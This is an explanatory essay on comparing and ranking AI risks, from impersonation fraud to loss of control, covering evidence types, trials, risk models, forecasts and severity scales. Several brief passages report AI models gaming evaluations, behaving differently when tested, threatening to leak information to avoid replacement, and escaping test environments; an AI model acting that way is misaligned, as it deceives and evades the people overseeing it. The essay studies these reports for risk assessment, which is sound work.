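# How to prioritise AI risks that differ in kind and change over time

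## In what ways do AI risks differ?

AI risks are the possible harms from building and using artificial intelligence. They range from frauds that happen every day to catastrophes that have never happened. Governments, AI developers and researchers have limited money, staff and time, so they have to decide which risks to address first, which means comparing risks that have very little in common.

Four examples show how widely AI risks differ. In impersonation fraud, a criminal uses AI to copy the voice or face of a relative or company executive and persuade the victim to send money. Loss of entry-level work occurs when employers use AI for the tasks that people used to start their careers by doing. In an AI-aided biological attack, someone uses scientific help from an AI system to make and release a pathogen. Loss of human control over AI means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control,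 with no clear way of regaining it.

### Harm, risk, severity and likelihood

Harm is actual or potential damage to people, property, institutions, rights or the environment. A risk is the possibility of a harm. Severity is how bad the harm would be, and likelihood is the probability that it occurs within a stated period. The period matters because a 1 per cent chance each year comes to almost 10 per cent over a decade.

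The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-Related Risk*, illustrate this with volcanoes: a huge but very unlikely eruption can carry less risk than a moderate one that is far more likely. To use invented numbers, an eruption that would kill 10,000 people and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year contributes 1 expected death a year. An eruption at a second volcano that would kill 50 people and has a 1 in 10 chance contributes 5. Expected harm is the sum of probability times severity over all possible outcomes, so if the second volcano also has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 2,000 people, its total rises to 7.

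People use the word "risk" more loosely than this. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, finds four meanings in use: an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its consequences. Her example of the last is a chatbot with a 1 per cent chance of giving wrong medical advice and an average liability claim of $500,000, which gives an expected cost of $5,000 per consultation if every piece of wrong advice leads to a claim. Mixing these meanings causes problems in lists of risks, which may include both a cause, such as "insufficient testing", and an event it may contribute to, such as "AI takeover".

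### Evidence: from recorded harm to argument

An AI risk is empirical if people have already recorded its harm in real use. It is theoretical if the harm has not occurred, so that the case for it rests on argument, models or tests outside real use. These are two ends of a range, and many AI risks fall somewhere between them.

Impersonation fraud is at the empirical end, but it is still badly measured. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes executives who authorised transfers of millions to fraudsters and ordinary people who sent smaller sums to impostors posing as family. Systematic data on how often this happens and how much it costs remain scarce, the report finds, partly because embarrassed victims do not report it.

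Experiments have shown that AI can persuade people. In one that Bengio and colleagues cite, with 1,242 participants, people shifted their beliefs about trivia answers by 17 percentage points after talking to an AI system, compared with 9 points after talking to another person. Outside the laboratory, Bengio and colleagues found little systematic evidence that AI manipulation was widespread or worked better than manipulation by people.

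The evidence on biological weapons is mostly about what AI systems can supply. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, scored the feasibility of AI-written laboratory protocols on a ten-point scale. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*, bacteriology protocols passed the institute's threshold of five during 2025 and came close to nine by 2026. This is a real gain in capability, but it doesn't show whether an attacker could obtain the materials and do the work. Bengio and colleagues think it is hard to say how much those material barriers hold people back.

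The case for concern about loss of control rests most heavily on argument, but tests also provide some evidence. Models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Bengio and colleagues judged, from evidence published before December 2025, that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities for a loss of control. That judgement needs to be reassessed for each new generation of systems.

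The case for a single risk can also be partly empirical and partly theoretical. Bengio and colleagues report some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing, but no effect on overall employment. Economists disagree about whether far larger losses will follow. The evidence so far is of a small loss of entry-level work, and most of the feared harm remains theoretical.

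### Timing, and what "near-term" hides

The most common way of dividing AI risks has been by time, into "near-term" and "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that the division runs together four separate questions:

- whether the concern is with current AI systems or much more advanced ones (capabilities);
- whether the effects on society come at once or much later (impacts);
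- whether researchers understand the problem well or have to speculate (certainty);
- whether to look at effects of every size or chiefly at the very large ones (extremity).

Each question has many possible answers between its two poles, and merging the questions hides combinations that do not fit the stereotype. The main example is a current system with a very late effect. An algorithm in use today might entrench inequality so deeply that nobody can undo it. Loss of entry-level work could be a similar case. Present-day systems might do the damage, but its full extent might show only years later, when an occupation has too few experienced people.

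The merger also makes people misunderstand each other's arguments. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on it coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two sides really disagreed about how important the problem was and how much anyone could usefully do about it in advance.

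They concede that the four questions are linked, since anyone who cares most about very large effects will probably have to tolerate more speculation. But the link between advanced AI and the distant future looks weaker than it did in 2020. In late 2025, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland surveyed experts about catastrophic harm by 2030, including harm from AI with dangerous capabilities.

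### Sudden and cumulative onset

A cumulative risk is one where harm builds up through many small effects instead of happening all at once. Kasirzadeh applies this contrast to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity cannot recover. Under what she calls the decisive hypothesis, such a catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by an AI system far more capable than people. She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines an existential catastrophe as a single decisive moment.

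Her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that smaller disruptions wear down the ability of economies and political institutions to absorb shocks, until an event, perhaps a modest one, triggers an irreversible collapse. She compares the process to the build-up of greenhouse gases from many minor emissions. In her illustration, set in 2040, fabricated media have made public debate nearly impossible, insecure household devices let criminals attack power grids, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has removed nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025.

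Kasirzadeh's thought experiment shows that this path is coherent, but not how likely it is. If she is right, the ranking of everyday harms changes, because a fraud harms its victim and also slightly reduces the trust on which institutions depend. Her argument depends on whether small harms compound or societies recover between them. She allows for local recoveries but assumes that they do not keep up with the harms, and a critic could reasonably challenge that assumption.

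*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. This is sensible because a gradual loss gives people time to notice it, and also to get used to it. Cumulative harm is also harder to count. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* rates reported AI incidents on 13 types of harm, each with five levels of severity. Because it rates incidents one at a time, it misses harms that spread across many events. The Initiative gives the example of workers losing their jobs to AI.

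### Scale, reversibility, cause and who is harmed

The scale of a harm depends on how many people it reaches and how badly it hurts each of them. Zanotti and colleagues distinguish the source of harm from exposure (the people and things in its way) and vulnerability (how easily they are damaged). A weak source can pose a large risk when exposure is high. For example, ten million frauds of $10,000 each would cost $100 billion, which is one of the thresholds for catastrophic harm in the MIT and Queensland survey. Another is one million deaths. Chin instead sets the threshold at several million deaths or severe disruption of the social and political order worldwide, so the term "catastrophic" means little unless its threshold is stated.

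Reversibility is how far people can undo a harm. A bank can sometimes recover stolen money, but death is permanent. The source of a harm can be irreversible too. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), it can never recall them, and Bengio and colleagues count this among the particular problems of such models. Chin's seven dimensions leave out reversibility, although he cites other schemes that include it. He aims to match risks with safeguards, but someone deciding what to do first also needs to consider which harms are permanent.

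Bengio and colleagues sort the causes of AI risk into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks, which arise as AI spreads through society and the economy, without misuse or malfunction. Which safeguards can work depends on the cause. For example, checking customers' identities may stop a fraudster but won't help a trainee whose job has gone.

AI risks also differ in whom they harm. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that 96 per cent of deepfake videos (videos in which AI fakes a person's likeness) are pornographic, and the victims of sexual deepfakes are overwhelmingly women and girls. This would be lost in a total that counted every victim alike. Domino and Weedon (2026), in *Who Is AI Risk For?*, argue that people who present risk as an objective property of AI models have already chosen what to name and measure, and so which harms can wait. Theirs is an opinion piece, but it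 is hard to deny the narrower point that nobody can rank a harm that is missing from the list. Some harms also fall on people who had no part in the activity that caused them. Chin classes biological and chemical attacks as confined mainly to those directly involved, which is odd because most victims of an epidemic would have had nothing to do with the attacker or with AI.

The table compares the four cases on these differences. Nobody has measured the scale or reversibility of these harms, so those entries are judgements about how each harm would work.

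| | Impersonation fraud | Loss of entry-level work | AI-aided biological attack | Loss of human control over AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Recorded cases, no reliable totals | Early signs in some occupations; larger losses in dispute | Tests of what AI can supply; no known attack | Warning signs in tests; the outcome rests on argument |
| Timing | Now | Starting now, full effect over years | Uncertain; depends on AI capabilities and material barriers | Uncertain; depends on AI capabilities |
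| Scale | One person or firm at a time, many times over | Many people at the start of their careers | Possibly millions of people | Possibly everyone |
| Onset | Sudden for the victim, cumulative for society | Cumulative | Sudden | Sudden or cumulative |
| Reversibility | Partial | Partial and slow | None for deaths | Little or none |
| Cause | Misuse | Social change | Misuse | Malfunction, perhaps with social change |
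| Who is harmed | Victims of theft and the people impersonated | Young and new workers | The public, including people who never use AI | The public, possibly all of humanity |

In these four cases, the evidence is weakest where the harm would be largest in scale and hardest to reverse. Two people can therefore agree on every cell in the table and still rank the risks differently, because one gives priority to strength of evidence and the other to scale.

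### How the choice of groups changes a ranking

There are too many AI risks to fit in a table, so anyone who wants to rank them must first sort them into groups. The largest attempt so far is the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database. For *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) searched for existing lists and classifications of AI risks, kept 74 documents and extracted 1,725 risks from them. The first release held 777 risks from 43 frameworks (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy).

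Slattery and colleagues sorted the entries by cause and by domain. The first scheme records whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether they do so on purpose, and whether it happens before or after the system goes into use. The second has seven domains, such as "misinformation" and "malicious actors & misuse", which are divided into 24 groups. Impersonation fraud falls in the group for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and the loss of entry-level work falls in the group for inequality and declining job quality.

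The other two cases each fit two groups. A biological attack fits the group for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, and the group for AI with dangerous capabilities. Loss of control fits the dangerous capabilities group too, as well as the group for AI that pursues its own goals. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap is deliberate. Some groups are also not harms themselves. "Competitive dynamics", for example, covers companies and states that race each other and cut corners on safety. Peter Slattery called it "an instrumental risk that creates other risks" in Exame's *Os perigos mais urgentes da IA, segundo o MIT* (2026).

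The repository shows which AI risks people have written about. On average, a source document covered 8 of the 24 groups of risks, and only 7 per cent of the documents mentioned risks from several AI systems interacting. Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe each risk is, so a group that receives a lot of attention is not necessarily dangerous.

How groups of risks rank depends partly on where the boundaries between them are drawn. Suppose three groups have expected harms of 100, 70 and 60 on a common scale. If the first is split into parts of 55 and 45, those parts rank third and fourth, even though the total expected harm is the same.

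The way risks are grouped can also affect real rankings. The MIT and Queensland researchers asked their experts to name their top three concerns among the 24 groups. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 per cent, followed by power centralisation (23.5), disinformation and influence (22.1), and loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6 each). If the list had separated weapons from cyberattacks, and the experts who chose the joint group had divided evenly, each half would have had 13.4 per cent and ranked no higher than fifth. To stay first, one half would have needed almost nine-tenths of those experts. But because each expert had three choices, some might have named both halves, which could have given the same concern two high places and pushed other groups down.

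Merging groups can raise their ranking. Disinformation and the loss of a shared reality are similar, and another author might well have combined them. On the published figures, the combined group would have come first unless more than 16.9 per cent of the panel had named both.

Adding up the groups' probabilities does not solve the problem. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reported that the researchers warned against it because the groups overlap and the scenarios behind them may interact. A better check is to redo a ranking with neighbouring groups merged and broad ones split, and to trust the positions that stay the same.

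## How is a risk that has never happened weighed against one that happens every day?

Banks, police forces and victims have direct experience of impersonation fraud. An AI-aided epidemic has never happened, so its likelihood has to be estimated from tests, trials, models, expert judgement and argument. Each kind of evidence has its own typical errors. An analyst who knows whether a source tends to overstate or understate the risk can allow for that, at least roughly, before comparing the epidemic with the fraud.

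### Incident records

Incident records cover harms that somebody noticed, connected with AI and reported. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that gathers media reports of AI incidents and hazards (events that could have led to harm) and sorts them automatically. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) puts the monitor's total at about 2,700 records in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025 and over 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026.

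That is a rise of about 70 per cent from 2024 to 2025. If 2026 continues at the pace of its first eight months, its total will be about 50 per cent higher than 2025's. But the monitor counts records, and the number of records can rise without any increase in harm. Suppose 10,000 incidents happened in each of 2024 and 2025, and the media covered 27 per cent of them in 2024 and 46 per cent in 2025. The totals would be 2,700 and 4,600, even though the number of incidents had not changed. The World Internet Conference warns that media coverage, reporting biases and changes in how the monitor collects reports can all affect the totals.

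Growth in use also makes incident totals harder to interpret. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If use doubles while incidents rise by 70 per cent, total harm may rise even though the risk to each user falls. Harm from AI probably did grow between 2024 and 2026, because more people were using more capable systems, but the monitor's totals are a poor guide to how much it grew.

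Very different events also count equally in the records. A voice-cloning fraud that costs a company millions is one record, and a disputed automated decision may be one too. Counts of common crimes are likely to be far too low, since many victims don't report them and journalists rarely cover ordinary fraud. Novel or spectacular cases get more attention, so they are overrepresented.

Researchers have to look for slow harms in general statistics, where the cause is hard to establish. The World Internet Conference cites a Bank of Korea study of employment between June 2022 and June 2026. The number of workers aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000, and 268,000 of those jobs were in industries highly exposed to AI. Employment of people in their fifties rose in the same industries. This pattern would be expected if AI were replacing entry-level work, but changes in hiring practices also contributed, and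 the study could not separate the two effects.

### Capability tests

A capability test measures what an AI system can do under set conditions. Such tests are especially valuable because they provide evidence before harm occurs. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies released models with extra safeguards during 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons. This is a weaker finding than showing that the models would help, though the two are easily confused.

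Tests tend to exaggerate real-world danger when they are easier than real conditions. Leading models have carried out multi-step attacks on their own in simulated computer networks with no active defences. According to the World Internet Conference, they still could not complete a full attack on a well-defended target. Biology tests have a similar weakness, because experts write the questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or recognise a wrong answer.

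Tests can also miss some of a model's abilities. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so a dangerous capability can go unnoticed until after release. Testers may also examine a model by itself, even though its users will connect it to software tools and let it act over long periods. Tests can therefore understate what a system can do while overstating what people would achieve with the abilities testers found.

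### Controlled trials of what AI adds

A controlled trial comes closer to measuring harm. Researchers give AI to one randomly chosen group, withhold it from another and compare how well the two groups do. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran what they describe as the largest such trial in a physical laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

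The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The participants received safety training, but nobody taught them laboratory technique or told them which materials to choose.

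The main endpoint was completion of three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 with the internet only (6.6 per cent). Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by three-quarters or multiplying them by more than two and a half.

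Hong and colleagues calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so this result does not rule out a benefit from AI. Other measures favoured AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others, and at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group got that far. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves some caution. The best reading of the whole trial still seems to be that AI helped modestly.

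The participants' experience helps explain why high test scores did not lead to high completion rates. The models often supplied the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to see it as less useful, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

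Some features of the trial overstate the risk of an attack, and others understate it. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and separate tasks, so they did not have to obtain materials or run a whole project, as an attacker would. But a determined attacker might have more time, and more skill with AI than four hours of training can give. The models also date from mid-2025, and developers have since released several more capable generations. Trials take so long to run and publish that they nearly always describe older models, so they are likely to underestimate what current ones add. They also do not measure how many people would attempt an attack.

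### Quantitative risk models

A quantitative risk model combines such fragments of evidence into one estimate. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine of these models for AI-aided cyberattacks. Many of the team work at SaferAI, a research organisation that specialises in measuring AI risk. The model they describe most fully concerns ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand money to release them.

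The analysis begins with a narrow scenario because nobody can attach numbers to a vaguer one. A gang of about ten people exploits a known flaw in internet-facing software to attack a firm with 75 to 250 employees. The gang encrypts the firm's data and also copies it, so that it can threaten to publish it, and hopes for an average ransom of about $100,000.

The next step is to estimate the risk without AI. Murray and colleagues put the number of such gangs at 10, with a plausible range from 1 to 40, and the attacks that each attempts in a year at 200, with a range from 75 to 500. They then divide the attack into stages, using a public catalogue of attackers' methods called MITRE ATT&CK, and estimate the chance of success at each stage for a gang that has come through the previous one. They treat preparation as certain to succeed. These are their estimates for the remaining stages, up to the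 encryption of the victim's files:

| Stage of the attack | Low estimate | Most likely | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Running malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Finding valuable systems and data | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Spreading to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Collecting the data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
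| Keeping control of the malicious software | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Copying the data out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Encrypting the files | 60% | 80% | 90% |

The attack succeeds only if every stage succeeds, so its chance of success is the product of the chances for each stage. Using the most likely values, that is 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80, or about 6.4 per cent. Ten gangs with 200 attempts each make 2,000 attempts a year, of which about 128 would succeed. Using the model's estimate of 30 per cent for the chance that a victim pays, about 38 of those would bring in a ransom.

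Experts then look at a set of hacking problems of rising difficulty and estimate how each number would change if criminals had an AI system that could solve problems up to a given level. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI raised the chance of getting in from 60 to 75 per cent and the chance of running malicious code from 50 to 60 per cent, and drew in five more gangs. These changes, each modest by itself, multiply the number of successful attacks by 1.25, 1.2 and 1.5, or 2.25 in total. Successful attacks would rise from 128 to 288 a year. At an invented average loss of $500,000 per attack, the expected harm would rise from $64 million to $144 million a year.

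The last step is to work out how uncertain the result is. The model yields about one successful attack in 12 years with every input at its low estimate, and about 8,500 a year with every input at its high estimate. The inputs are very unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so Murray and colleagues have a computer draw a value from each range, multiply the values and repeat this many times. The spread of the results is the range for the risk. This method also corrects a flaw in the simple multiplication above, because multiplying the most likely values does not necessarily give the average.

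A range is only as reliable as the numbers used to calculate it. The figure of ten gangs rests on an assumed 700 criminal groups and individuals who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by others. Murray and colleagues assumed that about a third of these, which they took as 200, were gangs of the right size. They then assumed that 40 per cent of those gangs attacked firms of the right size, that 40 per cent of those both copied and encrypted data, and that 29 per cent of those got in through software flaws. They had three rough estimates of attempts per year (150, 350 and 400) and settled on 200. Much of this is guesswork, but because the assumptions are stated, a critic can dispute the 29 per cent instead of arguing about whether cybercrime is "high risk".

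The results depend heavily on who supplies the estimates. AI at the level of late 2025 raised the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two, espionage by top-level state hackers and ransomware attacks on large firms. Those decreases are strange and may be partly an artefact. Only nine of the 43 human experts the team approached took part, and they had time for only one scenario, so AI models simulating experts estimated AI's effect in the other eight. In the scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70 per cent lower than the human experts'. Murray and colleagues rightly advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

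The models leave out new defences and assume that criminals get past an AI system's safeguards, which pushes the estimates up, but they also capture rare, enormous losses poorly, which pushes the estimates down. Attacks that do not yet happen are a harder problem. If no amateur hackers attack uranium plants today, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it by any effect of AI still gives zero. Someone then has to supply a number from judgement alone, as is usually the case with theoretical risks.

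### Expert judgement and forecasts

Expert elicitation is a structured way of collecting such judgements. Murray and colleagues asked each of their human experts for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the truth lay between those two values. The experts then discussed their reasons and estimated again. The MIT and Queensland survey of 2025 also used repeated rounds of expert judgement.

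Elicitation measures what informed people believe, so it cannot supply facts that none of them has. On advanced AI, they also often lack common ground. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) attribute the lack of a stable scientific consensus to the pace of technical change. They add that most AI-specific risk management standards predate general-purpose systems, so experts cannot simply rely on an agreed procedure either.

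Experts also differ in how well they judge their own uncertainty. Someone whose estimate is far from everyone else's has a reason to give a wide range. Murray and colleagues scored how closely their experts followed this pattern, from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match), and the scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline for a particular input and gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, which would mean that AI hindered the criminals.

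In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the best-known comparison of forecasters on extreme risks. It brought together specialists in particular risks and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Participants exchanged arguments for months, with prizes for persuading others, but this did little to close the eightfold gap.

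It would help to know which group is better calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which they give a 10 per cent chance happen about one time in ten. In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's short-range forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Neither group was clearly more accurate overall. Both had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance to this happening by 2025, and the specialists 8.6 per cent. But people who did well on the short-range questions were not consistently more or less worried about extinction, so the scores do not show whose long-range view to trust.

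In the biology trial, forecasters made the opposite mistake. Before the results were known, specialists and superforecasters expected 27 per cent of the AI group and 12 per cent of the internet group to complete the core tasks, but only 5.2 and 6.6 per cent did. They had overestimated the novices, and probably also how much AI would help them. One tournament and one trial are limited evidence, but together they suggest that forecasters underestimate AI's abilities and overestimate the immediate effect of those abilities in the physical world. If so, the two errors partly cancel in a forecast of AI-aided biological attack, and nobody knows which is larger.

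Each group's background gives some reason to doubt its estimates. People who already fear a catastrophe may be more likely to make a career of studying it, which would push the specialists' estimates up. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions with short deadlines, where it helps to assume that the future will resemble the past. That habit could lead them to underrate a risk without precedent. Waiting until 2100 will not show which group was right. If humanity has died out, nobody will be left to check the forecasts. If it has survived, the result will barely favour either group, because a forecaster who put the risk of extinction at 0.38 per cent will have given survival a 99.6 per cent chance, and one who put it at 3 per cent will have given survival a 97 per cent chance.

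### Theoretical argument

For some risks, the evidence is mostly reasoning about how the harm could happen. Such arguments, like Kasirzadeh's account of a gradual collapse, can show which conditions the harm requires, but not how likely those conditions are.

A simplified argument for loss of control might have five premises: developers build systems far more capable than people, some of those systems have harmful aims, testing misses those aims, the systems gain real power, and people fail to take it back. If each premise has an 80 per cent chance of being true given the previous ones, the conclusion has about a 33 per cent chance. At 50 per cent each, it has about a 3 per cent chance. Two people who both find every step plausible can therefore reach estimates that differ by a factor of ten.

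A detailed story tends to feel more likely than it is, because readers judge how well the steps fit together and forget that each one could fail. Multiplying separate probabilities for each step can instead make the estimate too low, because one failure can make the next more likely. If testing has missed an AI's harmful aim, for example, people may also be slow to notice its bid for power. The same harm may also come about in several ways, and an estimate for one leaves out the others, including those nobody has thought of.

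Conclusions about risk sometimes rest on a lack of proof that a technology is safe. The World Internet Conference states that humanity has no rigorous scientific guarantee that an AI system well beyond human ability would stay controllable. That is true and a good reason to investigate, but it does not show how likely a loss of control is, since very few technologies come with a rigorous guarantee.

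Researchers can, however, test some premises one at a time. Many arguments about control rest partly on the premise that an AI system might resist being switched off. In experiments by Anthropic, set in fictional companies, some models from several developers threatened to reveal sensitive information to avoid being replaced. Nobody was harmed, but the premise is no longer pure speculation, because researchers have observed such resistance under contrived conditions. There is much less evidence for the later premises, about real power and a failure to regain control.

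### What a clean record shows

A common reason for dismissing a theoretical risk is that the harm has never happened. The strength of this reason depends on how often the harm would have occurred if the risk were real. If a type of fraud normally has 100 victims a month, a month with no recorded victims almost certainly means that the fraud has stopped or the records have failed.

A rare catastrophe is different, because four years without it are only weak evidence about whether its annual risk is 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent. The chance of four years without it is 96 per cent at the higher risk and 99.96 per cent at the lower. Someone who initially thought the two risks equally likely would, after those four years, lower the probability of the higher one from 50 per cent to 49 per cent.

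Capable general-purpose chatbots have been in wide use for about four years, and a record that short can exclude little. If the annual risk is constant, four years without an event rule out, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, only annual risks above about 53 per cent. Ruling out an annual risk of 1 per cent would take about 300 years without an event.

Even this small reassurance disappears for a harm that AI systems were not yet able to cause. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of 2025 lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control. If they were right, the years without one up to then provide no evidence about systems that have those abilities.

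The absence of small failures is stronger evidence of safety when large disasters tend to follow small ones. If only one serious control failure in 1,000 ended in catastrophe, people would normally see hundreds of lesser failures first, so seeing none would be reassuring. But lesser failures have now occurred, as developers disclosed in 2026 that AI models had got out of test environments and into real computer systems. Nobody knows what fraction of such failures could grow into something far worse. To estimate it, governments would need to collect reports of near misses as well as harms. The World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries it assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for doing so.

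With errors this large, it is sensible to compare the range of estimates for a daily harm with the range for one that has never happened. In an invented example, recorded losses from a fraud come to $1 billion a year, and victims report between a tenth and a half of what they lose, so the true figure is between $2 billion and $10 billion a year. An AI-aided epidemic would cost $1 trillion, and its likelihood is between 0.01 and 1 per cent a year, so its expected harm is between $100 million and $10 billion a year. These ranges overlap, so nobody could tell from them which risk is larger.

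The comparison does show what to find out next. A survey of fraud victims could narrow the range for fraud within months. A trial with current models could narrow the range for the epidemic, but by less, because it wouldn't show how many people would attempt an attack. If the epidemic's likelihood turned out to be below 0.2 per cent a year, its expected harm would be lower than the lowest estimate for fraud, and fraud would rank higher, at least on this measure.

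## How can harms of different kinds be put into one order?

The estimates for fraud and for an AI-aided epidemic were comparable only because both were in dollars. Most AI harms have no obvious price. An epidemic kills people, a sexual deepfake humiliates its victim, and an automated decision can deny someone a right. Ranking such harms requires comparing their severity and then combining severity with likelihood. Every method for doing this involves value judgements, which are harder to see in some methods than in others.

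### Money and years of healthy life

Economists compare deaths with financial losses using the value of a statistical life. This is the amount people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $130 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $13 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life is $13 million. US government departments have used similar figures in recent years.

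At that value, an attack that killed 1,000 people would be as bad as $13 billion of fraud. But the figure comes from choices about small risks, and it makes little sense for very large ones. Eight billion deaths at $13 million each come to $104 quadrillion, hundreds of times the world's annual output. The figure also depends on wealth. Poor people can't afford to pay as much for safety, so applying the method strictly would value their lives less. Governments usually make the moral decision to avoid this by applying one figure to everyone in the country.

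Health researchers more often use the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which stands for one lost year of healthy life. The total for a harm is:

years of life lost to early death + (people made ill × years of illness × disability weight)

The disability weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death, and researchers derive it from surveys in which people compare states of health. Suppose, with invented figures, that sexual deepfakes cause 10,000 people two years of depression each, and that the weight is 0.15. A count of deaths or stolen money would miss this harm, but it amounts to 3,000 disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), the same as if 75 people had each died 40 years early.

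Neither measure captures harms to rights or democracy well. If a biased system rejects a woman's application for a flat, the harm counts as zero DALYs unless the rejection makes her ill. Her extra rent can be measured in money, but the discrimination itself is much harder to price. People usually demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so a survey on the value of privacy will produce a higher figure if it asks what compensation people would accept for losing it than if it asks what they would pay to protect it. Choosing between these questions means deciding beforehand whether people have a right to privacy.

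### Severity levels described in words

A severity scale describes each level of harm in words instead of putting a price on it. Much of the work on AI harms starts from the categories in *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The paper separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, such as discrimination or damage to democratic norms. An outsider can observe and verify tangible harm, but usually not intangible harm.

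CSET's annotators applied these ideas to about 100 AI incidents and disagreed more often about intangible harm than about tangible harm. In one incident, an AI camera at a Scottish football match kept mistaking the referee's bald head for the ball, so viewers missed the play. Hoffmann and Frase note that some people would call that a disappointment, while others might argue that the referee suffered emotional distress. People who can't agree on whether a harm happened are unlikely to agree on how severe it was.

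CSET's 2023 framework had no severity levels, which Hoffmann and Frase left to future work. Researchers at MIT later built a five-level scale on CSET's categories. The version that MIT FutureTech, a research group there, published for the MIT and Queensland survey covers ten kinds of harm. These are four of them, in shortened form:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Human and civil rights | Democratic norms |
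|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Limited restrictions at most | Minor violations at most |
| 2 Minor | Moderate or severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Significant or severe restrictions on thousands of people | Election interference and widespread misinformation |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million | Major violations affecting thousands | Systematic voter suppression |
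| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systematic violations affecting up to millions | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Complete abolition of rights, up to a global catastrophe | Global collapse of democracy |

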